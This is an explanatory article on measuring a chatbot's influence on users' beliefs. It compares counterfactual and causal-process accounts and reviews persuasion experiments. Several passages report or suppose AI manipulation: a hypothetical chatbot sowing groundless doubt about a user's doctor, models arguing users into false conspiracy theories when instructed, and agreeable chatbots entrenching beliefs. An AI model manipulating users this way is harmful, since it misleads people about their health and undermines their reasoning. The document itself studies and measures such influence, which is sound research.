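# Measuring an AI system's influence on a user's beliefs: counterfactual and process-based accounts

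## What it means to say that a chatbot influenced a belief

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text how to produce plausible replies. People ask chatbots about their health and their money, and some finish a conversation believing something they did not believe at the start. The chatbot's influence on such a belief is what its words contributed to it.

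In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen says that an AI system influences someone when it convinces her of something she "wouldn't have otherwise believed". A 2023 draft of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), similarly prohibits certain manipulative techniques if, among other conditions, they lead a person to a decision she would not otherwise have taken. Both compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which is the central idea of the counterfactual account of influence.

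People often say that a belief came from someone even when the believer would have formed it anyway. If Ana tells Ben that a restaurant has closed and he believes her, his belief came from Ana, even if he would have learned the same thing from a sign on the restaurant door an hour later. On the process account, words influence a belief when a connected chain of events runs from the words to the belief. In most conversations, the process and counterfactual accounts agree, and a researcher can measure influence without choosing between them. They disagree when something else, such as the sign, would have produced the same belief.

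### Measuring a belief

Philosophers and statisticians call the strength of a person's belief in a claim her credence, and they express it as a number from 0 (certain the claim is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Survey researchers usually ask for it on a scale from 0 to 100.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) illustrates the method. Each participant described a conspiracy theory she found convincing and explained why. A language model condensed her answer into a single statement, and she rated her confidence in it on a slider from 0 ("Definitely false") through 50 ("Uncertain") to 100 ("Definitely true"). She then talked with a chatbot, which in most versions of the experiment argued against the theory, and rated the same statement again. A participant who moves from 80 to 60 has lowered her credence from 0.8 to 0.6.

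Some of those 20 points may have nothing to do with the chatbot. People's ratings vary a little from one moment to the next. Costello and colleagues analysed only people whose first rating was 50 or above, which is sensible because they wanted to study believers. But that rule includes a person who usually answers around 45 and happened to answer 55, and excludes a person who usually answers around 55 and happened to answer 45. When the included people rate the statement again, their average will therefore tend to fall a little whatever the chatbot wrote, an effect called regression to the mean.

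Answering the questionnaire can also change people's beliefs. Spelling out the evidence for a belief may expose gaps in it, and in the standard procedure participants did this just before their first rating, so the order of the questions could have affected that rating. Costello and colleagues therefore had one group give the rating first. They also worried about the statement being rated, which often included the participant's own evidence. A participant might concede that one piece of evidence was wrong and lower her rating while still believing the theory. Another group rated a statement without those details. Belief still fell in both groups, which is good evidence that neither the question order nor the added details explain the fall.

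Regression to the mean needs a different remedy, a comparison group. In the second of the two experiments, 203 of the 903 participants talked with the AI about an unrelated topic: firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. If ratings of the conspiracy theory also fall in this group, the AI's counterarguments cannot be the reason, and only the extra fall among the other participants counts towards the AI's influence.

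*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines a chatbot's effect by comparison with a control group. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation. The effect is the average final rating among people whom a chatbot tried to persuade, minus the average final rating in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If both groups start at 50, and the first group ends at 62 and the control group at 53, the first group's rating has risen by 12 points but the effect is 9. The subtraction works because random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start. By this measure, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by about 12 percentage points.

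That figure is an average, so it can show that the chatbot shifted beliefs across the group without showing whose beliefs it shifted. Everyone might have moved by 12 points, or a quarter of the participants might have moved by 48 while the rest didn't move at all. Gabriel and colleagues point out that in many cases it may be impossible to tell whether an attempt at influence succeeded, because a person's beliefs often have several sources that nobody can neatly separate.

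A slider may also measure something other than belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In the health studies, participants chose a topic such as sleep and read about two invented supplements. One of the sleep supplements worked faster than the other but was more likely to leave the user groggy in the morning. Participants marked their preference from 0 to 100, then either talked with a model or turned over information cards, and marked it again. Their preference could change without any change in belief, because someone could believe the same things about both supplements but decide that she minds grogginess less than she thought. Agreement with a political opinion probably lies somewhere between a preference and a degree of belief,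 so ten points on one of these scales need not mean the same thing as ten points on another.

### Causal diagrams, interventions and counterfactuals

The comparison group is a practical way to answer a question about causes. Researchers can draw such questions as causal diagrams, in which each circle is a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts to a user to get as many clicks as possible. A diagram of this example has three circles, labelled "posts", "opinion" and "clicks". An arrow runs from posts to opinion, because what the user reads can change what she thinks. Another runs from opinion to clicks, and a third runs directly from posts to clicks, because some posts are more tempting than others.

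The diagram comes with a set of rules, one for each variable. The rule for the user's opinion determines it from the posts she saw and a term, usually written ε, for everything about her that the diagram leaves out, such as her upbringing or her mood that day.

An intervention, written do(D = d), sets the variable D to the value d regardless of its usual causes. The arrows into D in the causal diagram no longer matter, while the arrows out of it work as before. For example, pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" does not change the weather. Random assignment comes very close to an intervention. People who seek out a chatbot to argue about politics may differ from people who don't, but when a coin toss decides who has the conversation, those differences cannot explain the result.

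A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person under a different setting. Here, it is the opinion she would have formed if her week had been the same until the posts appeared, only the posts had been different, and events had then run their course. In mathematical notation, ε stays fixed while D changes, and the resulting opinion is written O_d(ε). No one can observe both outcomes for the same person, so experiments compare groups of people and report averages.

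An intermediate step, or mediator, is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. In the recommender example, the user's opinion is an intermediate step between posts and clicks. Everitt and colleagues show how to isolate the effect that passes through it. They keep the posts the user sees the same, but give her the opinion that a different set of posts would have produced, and work out how often she would then click. Any difference in clicks must come from the change in her opinion, since the posts she sees have not changed. This is called a nested counterfactual because it places one "what if" inside another.

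### Persuasion and manipulation

None of this distinguishes good influence from bad. A chatbot that explains the evidence on vaccines may move a user's slider rating as far as one that frightens the user away from vaccines.

Rational persuasion and manipulation are usually distinguished by how they influence a person. Rational persuasion gives her reasons to weigh, and succeeds only if those reasons hold up when she examines them. Manipulation impairs or bypasses her reasoning. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, an AI assistant that describes how exercise benefits the heart is persuading, while a fitness assistant that hides the risks of excessive training, or plays on a user's worries about her body to keep her using the app, is manipulating her. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a subset of persuasion, while Gabriel and colleagues list it as a separate mode of influence,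 though they allow that their categories may overlap. Lying is harder to classify because a liar does offer reasons. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that it counts as rational persuasion, because someone who goes to the beach on a false report of good weather has acted on what only looked like a reason.

Manipulation is much harder to define precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most definitions into three rough groups.

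On one family of accounts, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, would fit this definition, because the viewer would buy the drink without having thought about it. But a guilt trip is a standard example of manipulation, and its target does think about it and often knows what is going on. Widening the definition to every non-rational influence makes it cover too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to make an impression with clothes that are poor evidence of what she is usually like, yet few people would call her manipulative.

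Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. On this view, the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a groundless suspicion or undeserved guilt. This fits Iago, who leads Othello into unwarranted beliefs and emotions. It fits nagging less well, because a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't deceiving anyone.

Pressure accounts of manipulation start from cases such as nagging. On these accounts, the manipulator makes refusing worse for the other person, but not so much worse that the pressure amounts to coercion. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best option, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Most writers who defend pressure accounts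 claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people, and they leave cases such as Iago's deception of Othello to other accounts.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) joins the families with an "or" for AI systems that act only by producing text. On its definition, such a system manipulates a person when she responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because something bypassed her deliberation, because she adopted a faulty mental state, or because she was under pressure. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is broad and may include a joke that works by briefly fooling the listener, or a novel with a plot twist. They accept this because, for safety purposes, they would rather know about such behaviour even when it does no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a deeper objection, which is that an "or" does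 not explain what trickery and pressure have in common. Philosophers still disagree about this, and about whether manipulation requires intent or secrecy.

Influence is harder to measure when the manipulation and the belief concern different things. One tactic that Akbulut and colleagues look for in a model's messages is "inducing doubt in one's environment". A user who comes to doubt the people around her may change her mind about many things the chatbot never raised.

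### The doctor and the supplement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with her insomnia. Over several turns, the chatbot casts doubt on her doctor but never mentions a certain sleep supplement. If she loses trust in the doctor, she reads an online forum instead and ends up with credence 0.7 that the supplement is safe. If she keeps her trust, she asks the doctor and ends up with credence 0.3. The chatbot's remarks make her more likely to lose trust, though she might lose it without them, for example after a rushed appointment.

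| | She loses trust in the doctor | She keeps her trust |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the chatbot casts doubt | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability if the chatbot does not cast doubt | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Where she then looks for advice | An online forum | Her doctor |
| Her final credence that the supplement is safe | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the table, 0.6 and 0.2 are probabilities that something happens to her, while 0.7 and 0.3 are her own degrees of belief, equivalent to 70 and 30 on a survey slider. The causal diagram for this case is a chain in which the chatbot's remarks affect her trust in the doctor, her trust affects which source she consults, and the source affects her degree of belief. The remarks affect what she believes about the supplement only through this chain. None of this depends on whether the supplement is safe.

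Whether the chatbot manipulated her depends on details the numbers don't include. If the doctor has been careless and the chatbot explains how, it has given her a reason to look elsewhere. If the doubts are groundless, raising them would be manipulation under the trickery view.

Suppose the chatbot cast doubt on a user's doctor, she lost trust in the doctor and turned to a forum, and she now believes the supplement is probably safe. The counterfactual account measures the chatbot's influence by whether her belief would have been different after a conversation in which the chatbot didn't cast doubt on her doctor. The process account determines whether the belief came from the chatbot's remarks by tracing the steps that actually occurred, from the remarks to her loss of trust, to the forum, to the belief.

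## The counterfactual account: the difference from what the person would otherwise have believed

Gausen's definition, which also covers actions and feelings, requires an AI system to convince someone of something she wouldn't otherwise have believed. The counterfactual account drops the requirement to convince. It counts a chatbot as influencing a user's belief whenever the belief would otherwise have been different, whether the chatbot argued, hinted or talked about something else. Requiring the chatbot to convince the user would rule out the supplement example, since a chatbot that never mentions a supplement can hardly convince anyone that the supplement is safe.

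*Causation* (Lewis, 1973) gave this idea its best-known philosophical form. It begins with David Hume, who defined a cause as something that another thing regularly follows, then added that, "in other words", the second thing would never have existed without the first. Lewis thought these were two different ideas and that the second was more promising. A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm, for example, but the storm would have come without it. For Lewis, a cause must make "a difference from what would have happened without it".

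Lewis judged claims about what would have happened by comparing how closely possible worlds resemble ours. One such claim is that the user would have kept trusting her doctor if the chatbot had not cast doubt. It is true if some world where the chatbot casts no doubt and she keeps trusting her doctor is closer to ours than any world where it casts no doubt and she stops anyway.

The closest worlds normally share our past until just before the change. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001, revised 2024) explains the mistake this prevents. Suppose the user was already suspicious of doctors, and her suspicious questions drew out the chatbot's remarks. Someone might reason that if the chatbot had not made the remarks, she must not have been suspicious, and so would never have gone to the forum. This reasoning infers the absence of the cause from the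 absence of its effect, and so attributes the effects of her own suspicion to the chatbot. The proper comparison keeps her suspicion the same and changes only the chatbot's replies.

On Lewis's definition, when two events have both happened, the second depends causally on the first if it would not have happened without the first. This kind of dependence is all or nothing, whereas beliefs come in degrees. But Lewis also applied the idea to ranges of alternatives. A working barometer's reading, for example, depends on the air pressure because a different pressure would have produced a different reading. A user's final credence can depend on a chatbot's replies in the same way. Lewis later extended the definition to chance, so that an event can depend on something that made it much more likely without guaranteeing it. The user's loss of trust depends in this way on the chatbot's remarks about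 the doctor when those remarks raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.6.

Lewis distinguished causation from causal dependence. He counted a chain of dependent events as causation even when a backup cause would have produced the same result. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) called it obvious that the simplest counterfactual analysis breaks down. The counterfactual account of influence corresponds to what he called dependence.

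### Individual, average and total effects

Statisticians express the comparison with two numbers for each person. Let Y_i(1) be the credence that user i would end up with if the chatbot cast doubt on her doctor, and Y_i(0) the credence she would end up with if it didn't. The individual effect on her is the difference:

Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

If she would end at 0.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, the individual effect is 0.4.

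Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the impossibility of observing both numbers the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He points out that trying both conditions in turn, as one does with a light switch, rests on two assumptions, that the room responds in the same way whenever someone tries the switch and that the first flick doesn't affect the result of the second. A conversation breaks the second assumption, because a user who has already heard the doubts about her doctor can't go back and show what she would have believed without them. An identical twin wouldn't solve the problem either, unless the chatbot's remarks were the only relevant difference between the sisters, as the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes.

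Experiments therefore estimate an average effect. If E stands for the average over a population, then

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The second version is the useful one because its two averages can come from different people. If a coin toss decides which users hear the doubts, its result is unrelated to either of a user's two numbers. The average among users who heard the doubts then estimates the average if everyone had heard them, and the average among the other users estimates the average if nobody had.

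*A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) lists two further assumptions behind the notation: the treatment comes in only one version, and one person's treatment doesn't affect another person. Both are hard to satisfy with chatbots. No two conversations are the same, so an experiment measures the effect of talking to a certain chatbot with certain instructions, averaged over the different things it might write. People also talk to each other, which matters little when the participants are strangers recruited online. But if half the residents of a town use the chatbot, the other half will hear about its advice from friends, and their beliefs will be a poor guide to what the town would believe without it.

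The total effect is the difference that the chatbot's action makes through every route together. In the notation for interventions, it is

total effect = E[Y | do(D = 1)] − E[Y | do(D = 0)]

where D is 1 if the chatbot casts doubt and 0 if it doesn't. The word "average" tells us that the number combines many people, and the word "total" that it combines all the routes from the chatbot's remarks to their beliefs. A simple randomised experiment yields a number that is both.

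### The supplement example in numbers

In the supplement example, the mean credence comes from weighting each final credence by its probability:

- Mean credence with doubt cast: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54
- Mean credence without: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38
- Total effect: 0.54 − 0.38 = 0.16

So the chatbot raised average credence that the supplement is safe by 0.16, or 16 points on a survey slider, although it never mentioned the supplement. Each user ends at either 0.7 or 0.3, so nobody ends at the average of 0.54. If we say that a user believes the supplement is safe when her credence is above 0.5, then 60 users in 100 believe it after hearing the doubts and 20 in 100 believe it otherwise. An average shift of 16 points and 40 extra believers in every 100 describe the same result. Gausen's definition is closer to the count of believers, because it treats a person as either believing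 something or not, while most experiments report the average shift.

The main attraction of the counterfactual account is that it requires no list of manipulative tactics and no theory of the steps between the conversation and the belief. An experimenter could find the 0.16 difference by randomly assigning users to one of the two versions of the chatbot, waiting, and asking them about the supplement. She wouldn't need to have heard of the forum or to suspect that trust in doctors was involved. Someone who searched the transcripts for claims about supplements would find nothing.

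Gausen makes a related argument for randomised trials, which she calls the gold standard. Automated tests can detect persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but how well an argument works depends on who reads it, their prior beliefs and the setting. A trial includes these factors automatically. However, the experimenter still has to know which belief to ask about, and in this example the experimenter would have little reason to ask about the supplement.

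### AI against expert persuaders

Because the method doesn't depend on tactics, it can compare very different persuaders on one scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did this in four randomised experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were told to supply a lot of information, the strategy that had worked best in the 77,000-person study that Hackenburg and colleagues published a year earlier.

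The strong human opposition included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three returned for a second attempt after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

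| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group (points) | The AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was roughly 13 or 14 points. In the first two experiments, people were somewhat more likely to drop out of conversations with humans than with the AI, which could have made the randomly assigned groups less comparable. But only about 5% of people dropped out, and the AI still had a larger effect than the humans under pessimistic assumptions about who those people were.

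Earlier research attributed a language model's persuasive advantage over humans partly to emphatic words such as "completely" and "absolutely". In these conversations, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and still persuaded more people, so a checklist of tactics would have been a poor measure of its influence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims had larger effects. The experiment shows that length and speed together mattered. The evidence that factual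 claims in particular mattered is weaker, because the restriction changed several things at once.

The fourth experiment measured an action: how much of a £1 bonus participants donated after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

The size of such an effect also depends on when it is measured. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

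### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In those experiments each persuader argued for an assigned position. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether chatbots are better at correcting people than at misleading them. Across four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. They then randomly assigned each person, with equal odds, to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

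The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed almost all safeguards. Participants' average belief started at 55 on the 0–100 scale. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used an ordinary version of GPT-4o and produced similar results.

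The experiment had no control group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who chatted about an unrelated topic. Each person's first rating therefore serves as the estimate of what she would have believed without the conversation. This is a version of Holland's light switch assumption, and it may be slightly wrong. If ratings would have fallen by 2 points without the conversation, the true effects were a rise of 15.6 points and a fall of 10.1. The 25.7-point gap between the two groups is more reliable, because any drift common to both cancels out.

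In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when instructed to promote the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored those instructions and argued against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points, so judging GPT-5.2's influence from its instructions would have given the wrong direction.

### When an average hides opposite effects

The same data show how an average can mislead. If Costello and colleagues had combined the two halves of their first experiment, they would have found an average change of less than one point. Someone interested only in whether talking with this chatbot changes belief in conspiracy theories might have concluded that it doesn't. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot that tends to agree with its users could also produce an average change near zero, by making believers more certain and sceptics more sceptical.

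This is a good objection to relying on averages, but not to the counterfactual account itself, which defines influence for each person before any averaging. Everyone could be strongly affected and the average effect could still be zero. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers record the direction of belief change as well as its size. Researchers can also examine groups separately. When Costello and colleagues did this, they estimated that the gap between the two kinds of conversation was 17.5 points among the quarter of participants who were hardest to move and 39.1 points among the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions.

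The spread of results can show differences that the average misses. In the first experiment, the two average effects were about the same size, but 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Arguing against a theory led a minority to abandon it almost entirely, while arguing for it more often produced a modest rise. But the spread doesn't always help. If half of a chatbot's users move from 30 to 70 and the other half from 70 to 30, the group's final ratings look the same as its initial ones. Researchers would have to separate people by their first answer to detect the change.

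Some opposite effects remain hidden even then. Imagine 100 users in the supplement example who look alike on everything the researchers have measured. The experiment shows that 60 would lose trust in the doctor if the chatbot cast doubt, and 20 if it didn't. At least two patterns fit those figures:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Lose trust whatever the chatbot does | 20 | 0 |
| Lose trust only if the chatbot casts doubt | 40 | 60 |
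| Lose trust only if it doesn't | 0 | 20 |
| Keep their trust whatever it does | 40 | 20 |

In pattern B, the chatbot's criticism makes 20 users side with a doctor they would otherwise have given up on. Both patterns have the same average effect, 0.16, and the same final ratings. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two patterns because, as *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) explains, only one of a person's two possible outcomes ever occurs.

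This matters most when the question concerns one person. Suppose a user heard the doubts, lost trust in her doctor and now thinks the supplement is safe. The chatbot changed the beliefs of 40 of the 60 users in her position in pattern A, and of all 60 in pattern B. She can therefore infer from the experiment that the probability that the chatbot changed her belief is between two thirds and one. That range may be the best answer available to her or to a court hearing her complaint, while the average and a good set of subgroups may be enough for a regulator deciding whether a chatbot is fit for the public.

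### Equal effects for true and false claims

A second objection is that the effects of informing and misleading people can look alike. Costello and colleagues checked the conspiracy theories their participants named and classed 91% as false. People who moved towards the theories had therefore mostly become worse informed and those who moved away better informed, yet the two effects were about the same size. Participants' impressions didn't reveal the difference either. They rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them, at 4.1 compared with 3.8 out of 5. In the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people's sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what their partner said was inaccurate.

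A defender of the counterfactual account can reply that it was meant to measure influence, not to judge it. A teacher and a fraudster may change someone's mind by the same amount, and a measure of that change should give both the same score. To find out whether the conversation left the person better informed, a researcher can check whether the person's final belief is closer to the truth than it would otherwise have been.

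Comparing experimental conditions can also show how much a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on false claims. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect on belief when promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to about 4.6, while its effect when arguing against them hardly changed. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which it failed to argue for the theory at all and often argued against it.

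In the remaining conversations, however, the chatbot kept 64% of its earlier effect, largely by selecting true but suggestive facts and omitting context. A comparison with the truth would correctly count most of these users as misinformed, but it would give the same result if the chatbot had invented its evidence. It also would not identify a problem if a chatbot frightened someone into a true belief. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to examine what the chatbot wrote and how it influenced the user.

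## The process account: a causal chain from the system's words to the belief

On the process account, a chatbot influences a person's belief when a connected chain of events leads from its words to that belief. The main argument for this account comes from cases in which something else would have led the person to the same belief. The account might also provide an answer about an individual, for whom an experiment can give only a range of probabilities. If a user could retrace what she read, remembered and concluded, she might not need the experiment.

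But plenty of things happen after a conversation without resulting from it, so the account needs a test for a genuine chain.

### Marks and conserved quantities

Process theories of causation began with physics. A beam of light is a causal process, but the bright spot it makes as it sweeps along a wall isn't, even though the spot moves smoothly and predictably. The philosopher Wesley Salmon's 1984 test, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*, is whether a process can transmit a mark, meaning a local change to its structure. A red filter placed in the beam keeps the light red from there to the wall. A red filter held against the wall turns the spot red only while the spot crosses it.

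A process transmits a mark from point A to point B if an interaction at A changes a characteristic of the process, and the change persists at every point up to B without further interactions to sustain it. The characteristic must also be one that would have stayed the same if nothing had interacted with the process.

A message can carry a mark in roughly this sense. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that researchers tested a sleep supplement in Bergen, when the trial took place in Oslo. She reads the sentence, understands and remembers it, and infers that the supplement is safe. If she later tells a friend about the Bergen trial, the error has persisted through every step.

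Salmon's strict conditions don't fit this case, because forming a belief consists of interactions between what she reads and what she already knows about drug trials. Critics made the same objection about ordinary physical processes such as sound waves, which exist only through continual interactions with the air. Salmon's conditions also refer to what would have happened without interference, and Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that the mark theory collapses into a counterfactual theory.

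Salmon gave up marks in *Causality Without Counterfactuals* (1994) and adopted a version of Phil Dowe's theory. Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* defines a causal process as the history of an object that possesses a conserved quantity, such as energy, momentum or electric charge. A causal interaction occurs where two such histories cross and the objects exchange some of that quantity. Neither definition refers to what would have happened otherwise. A thrown rock breaks a window because it carries momentum to the glass and passes some of it on. A shadow has a shape and a speed but no momentum or other conserved quantity, so it is not a causal process.

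Every message a person reads starts a physical chain of this kind. The screen emits light, the light changes cells in her eyes, and signals travel from there to her brain. But the chain is much the same whether the message reads "safe" or "unsafe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a parallel objection from James Woodward. If a billiards player gets chalk on the white ball and then sinks the black with that ball, conserved quantities connect the chalk mark to the sinking, but the chalk mark didn't cause it. The typeface of a chatbot's message may likewise be connected to the reader's belief without causing it, and the theory gives no way to distinguish the typeface from the words.

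Dowe repairs the account by following one particular conserved quantity step by step and requiring a suitable interaction wherever the chain switches to a different quantity or object. This correctly implies that giving a rolling steel ball an electric charge plays no part in its hitting another ball. The repair doesn't help with beliefs, because confidence that a supplement is safe isn't an amount of any conserved quantity.

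For beliefs, then, the chain has to carry information. Information can arrive as light from a screen or sound from a speaker, and the chatbot still has it after passing it on. It can also change form along the way. For example, a user may forget the trial within a week and remember only the conclusion that the supplement is safe. But under this account, a sentence she scrolls past without reading has no influence on her, however persuasive it is.

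### Dependence and production

Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), gives the process account its best defence, partly because he concedes so much to the counterfactual account. He argues that people use the word "cause" for two relations: dependence, as Lewis defined it, and production, in which one event helps to bring about another. The two usually occur together, so people rarely notice the difference.

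Hall gives an example of dependence without production. Suzy flies a bomber on a mission, and her escort Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot did nothing to produce it. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing.

According to Hall, production follows three principles. It is transitive, so if a message produces a worry and the worry produces a belief, the message produces the belief. It is local, meaning that a chain without gaps in space or time connects the cause to its effect. And whether a chain is causal depends only on the chain itself and the laws of nature, not on any backup causes that were present. This last principle explains why Ben's belief about the restaurant came from Ana. Without the sign on the door, her words would clearly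 have produced his belief by the same steps, and adding the sign doesn't change those steps.

Hall turns this way of reasoning into a definition. He calls a set of events at one moment sufficient for a later event if the laws of nature guarantee the later event when only those events occur. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A simple situation has exactly one minimally sufficient set at each moment leading up to the effect, and with some further conditions on how the sets fit together, the events in these sets produce the effect. A chain of events in a more crowded situation counts as production if it matches a chain in a simple one.

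Hall calls this proposal speculative and limits it to deterministic laws. Nobody knows a law by which a message guarantees a belief, so a researcher can use the definition only as a guide. The definition also still involves a "what if" question. In Hall's rough paraphrase, a set of events is sufficient if the effect would still have happened had only those events occurred. The researcher therefore imagines the chain running by itself, rather than imagining the world without the chatbot's words as in the counterfactual account.

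Double prevention matters for beliefs too. Suppose a user reads a health forum every night and would also have asked her doctor, who would have warned her about the supplement, but the chatbot's remarks about the doctor stop her from asking. Her belief depends on those remarks, but the forum produced it. In the original supplement example, losing trust in the doctor also sends her to the forum, so an unbroken chain runs from the remarks to the belief, but no information about the supplement passes through the first part of it. The chatbot therefore influenced her if a chain of events is enough, but not if the chain must carry the content of the belief. The looser requirement seems better, since the strict one would exclude most indirect manipulation by definition.

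### Measuring information in bits

Information theory can measure how much information one thing passes to another. The entropy of a variable, written H, is the average number of bits needed to record its value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy, which measures how much one process helps to predict another beyond what the other's own past reveals. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives its simplest form:

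T(Y → X) = H(X_{t+1} | X_t) − H(X_{t+1} | X_t, Y_t)

Let X_t be the user's preference between two supplements on day t, and Y_t the supplement the chatbot recommends that day. The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the chatbot picks its recommendation by coin toss and the user always prefers that supplement the next day. Her preference today doesn't help predict her preference tomorrow, so the uncertainty about tomorrow's preference is 1 bit. Knowing today's recommendation removes all of that uncertainty, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit. If she followed the recommendation only 80% of the time, 0.72 bits of uncertainty would remain and the transfer entropy would be 0.28 bits.

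A researcher can compute this from records, without an experiment. Schreiber applied it to the heart rate and breathing rate of a sleeping patient and found that more information passed from heart to breath than the other way. He added that both might have been responding to a common trigger. The same problem would arise if a user and a chatbot both reacted to the same news story.

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example in which transfer entropy is a badly misleading measure of causal influence. In a version with a user and a chatbot, each starts out favouring a different one of two supplements, and both switch every day. The record of their opinions would be the same whether each copies the other's opinion from the day before or would switch whatever the other did.

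| | Each copies the other | Each switches regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy from chatbot to user | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Information flow from chatbot to user | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Transfer entropy is zero in both cases because the user's last opinion already predicts her next one perfectly. Ay and Polani's alternative, information flow, uses interventions. If D is what the chatbot does and B is the resulting belief, the flow is

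I(D → B) = Σ_d p(d) Σ_b p(b | do(d)) log₂ [ p(b | do(d)) / p*(b) ]

where p*(b) is the average of p(b | do(d)) over everything the chatbot might do. In words, the flow measures how far setting the chatbot's behaviour changes the probabilities of different beliefs. For the copying example, an experimenter must also set the user's own previous opinion, so as to see what the chatbot adds to it.

In the original supplement example, suppose the chatbot casts doubt on the doctor in half of all conversations. Of the users who hear the doubts, 60% end with credence 0.7, compared with 20% of the others. The remaining users in both groups end with 0.3. Overall, 40% of users end with 0.7. The entropy of that split is 0.97 bits, and the average entropy within the two groups is 0.85 bits, so the flow is about 0.12 bits. It would still be about 0.12 bits if the two final credences were 0.51 and 0.49, or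 if the forum made people more cautious than the doctor did. Bits measure how strongly the belief depends on the chatbot's behaviour, but not how far the belief moved or in which direction.

The information flow is also zero if a reliable backup would have produced the same belief whatever the chatbot did. So although its name suggests a process, the measure agrees with the counterfactual account in exactly the cases where the process account is supposed to differ. An experimenter could get a nonzero flow by removing the backup, but that would be another intervention.

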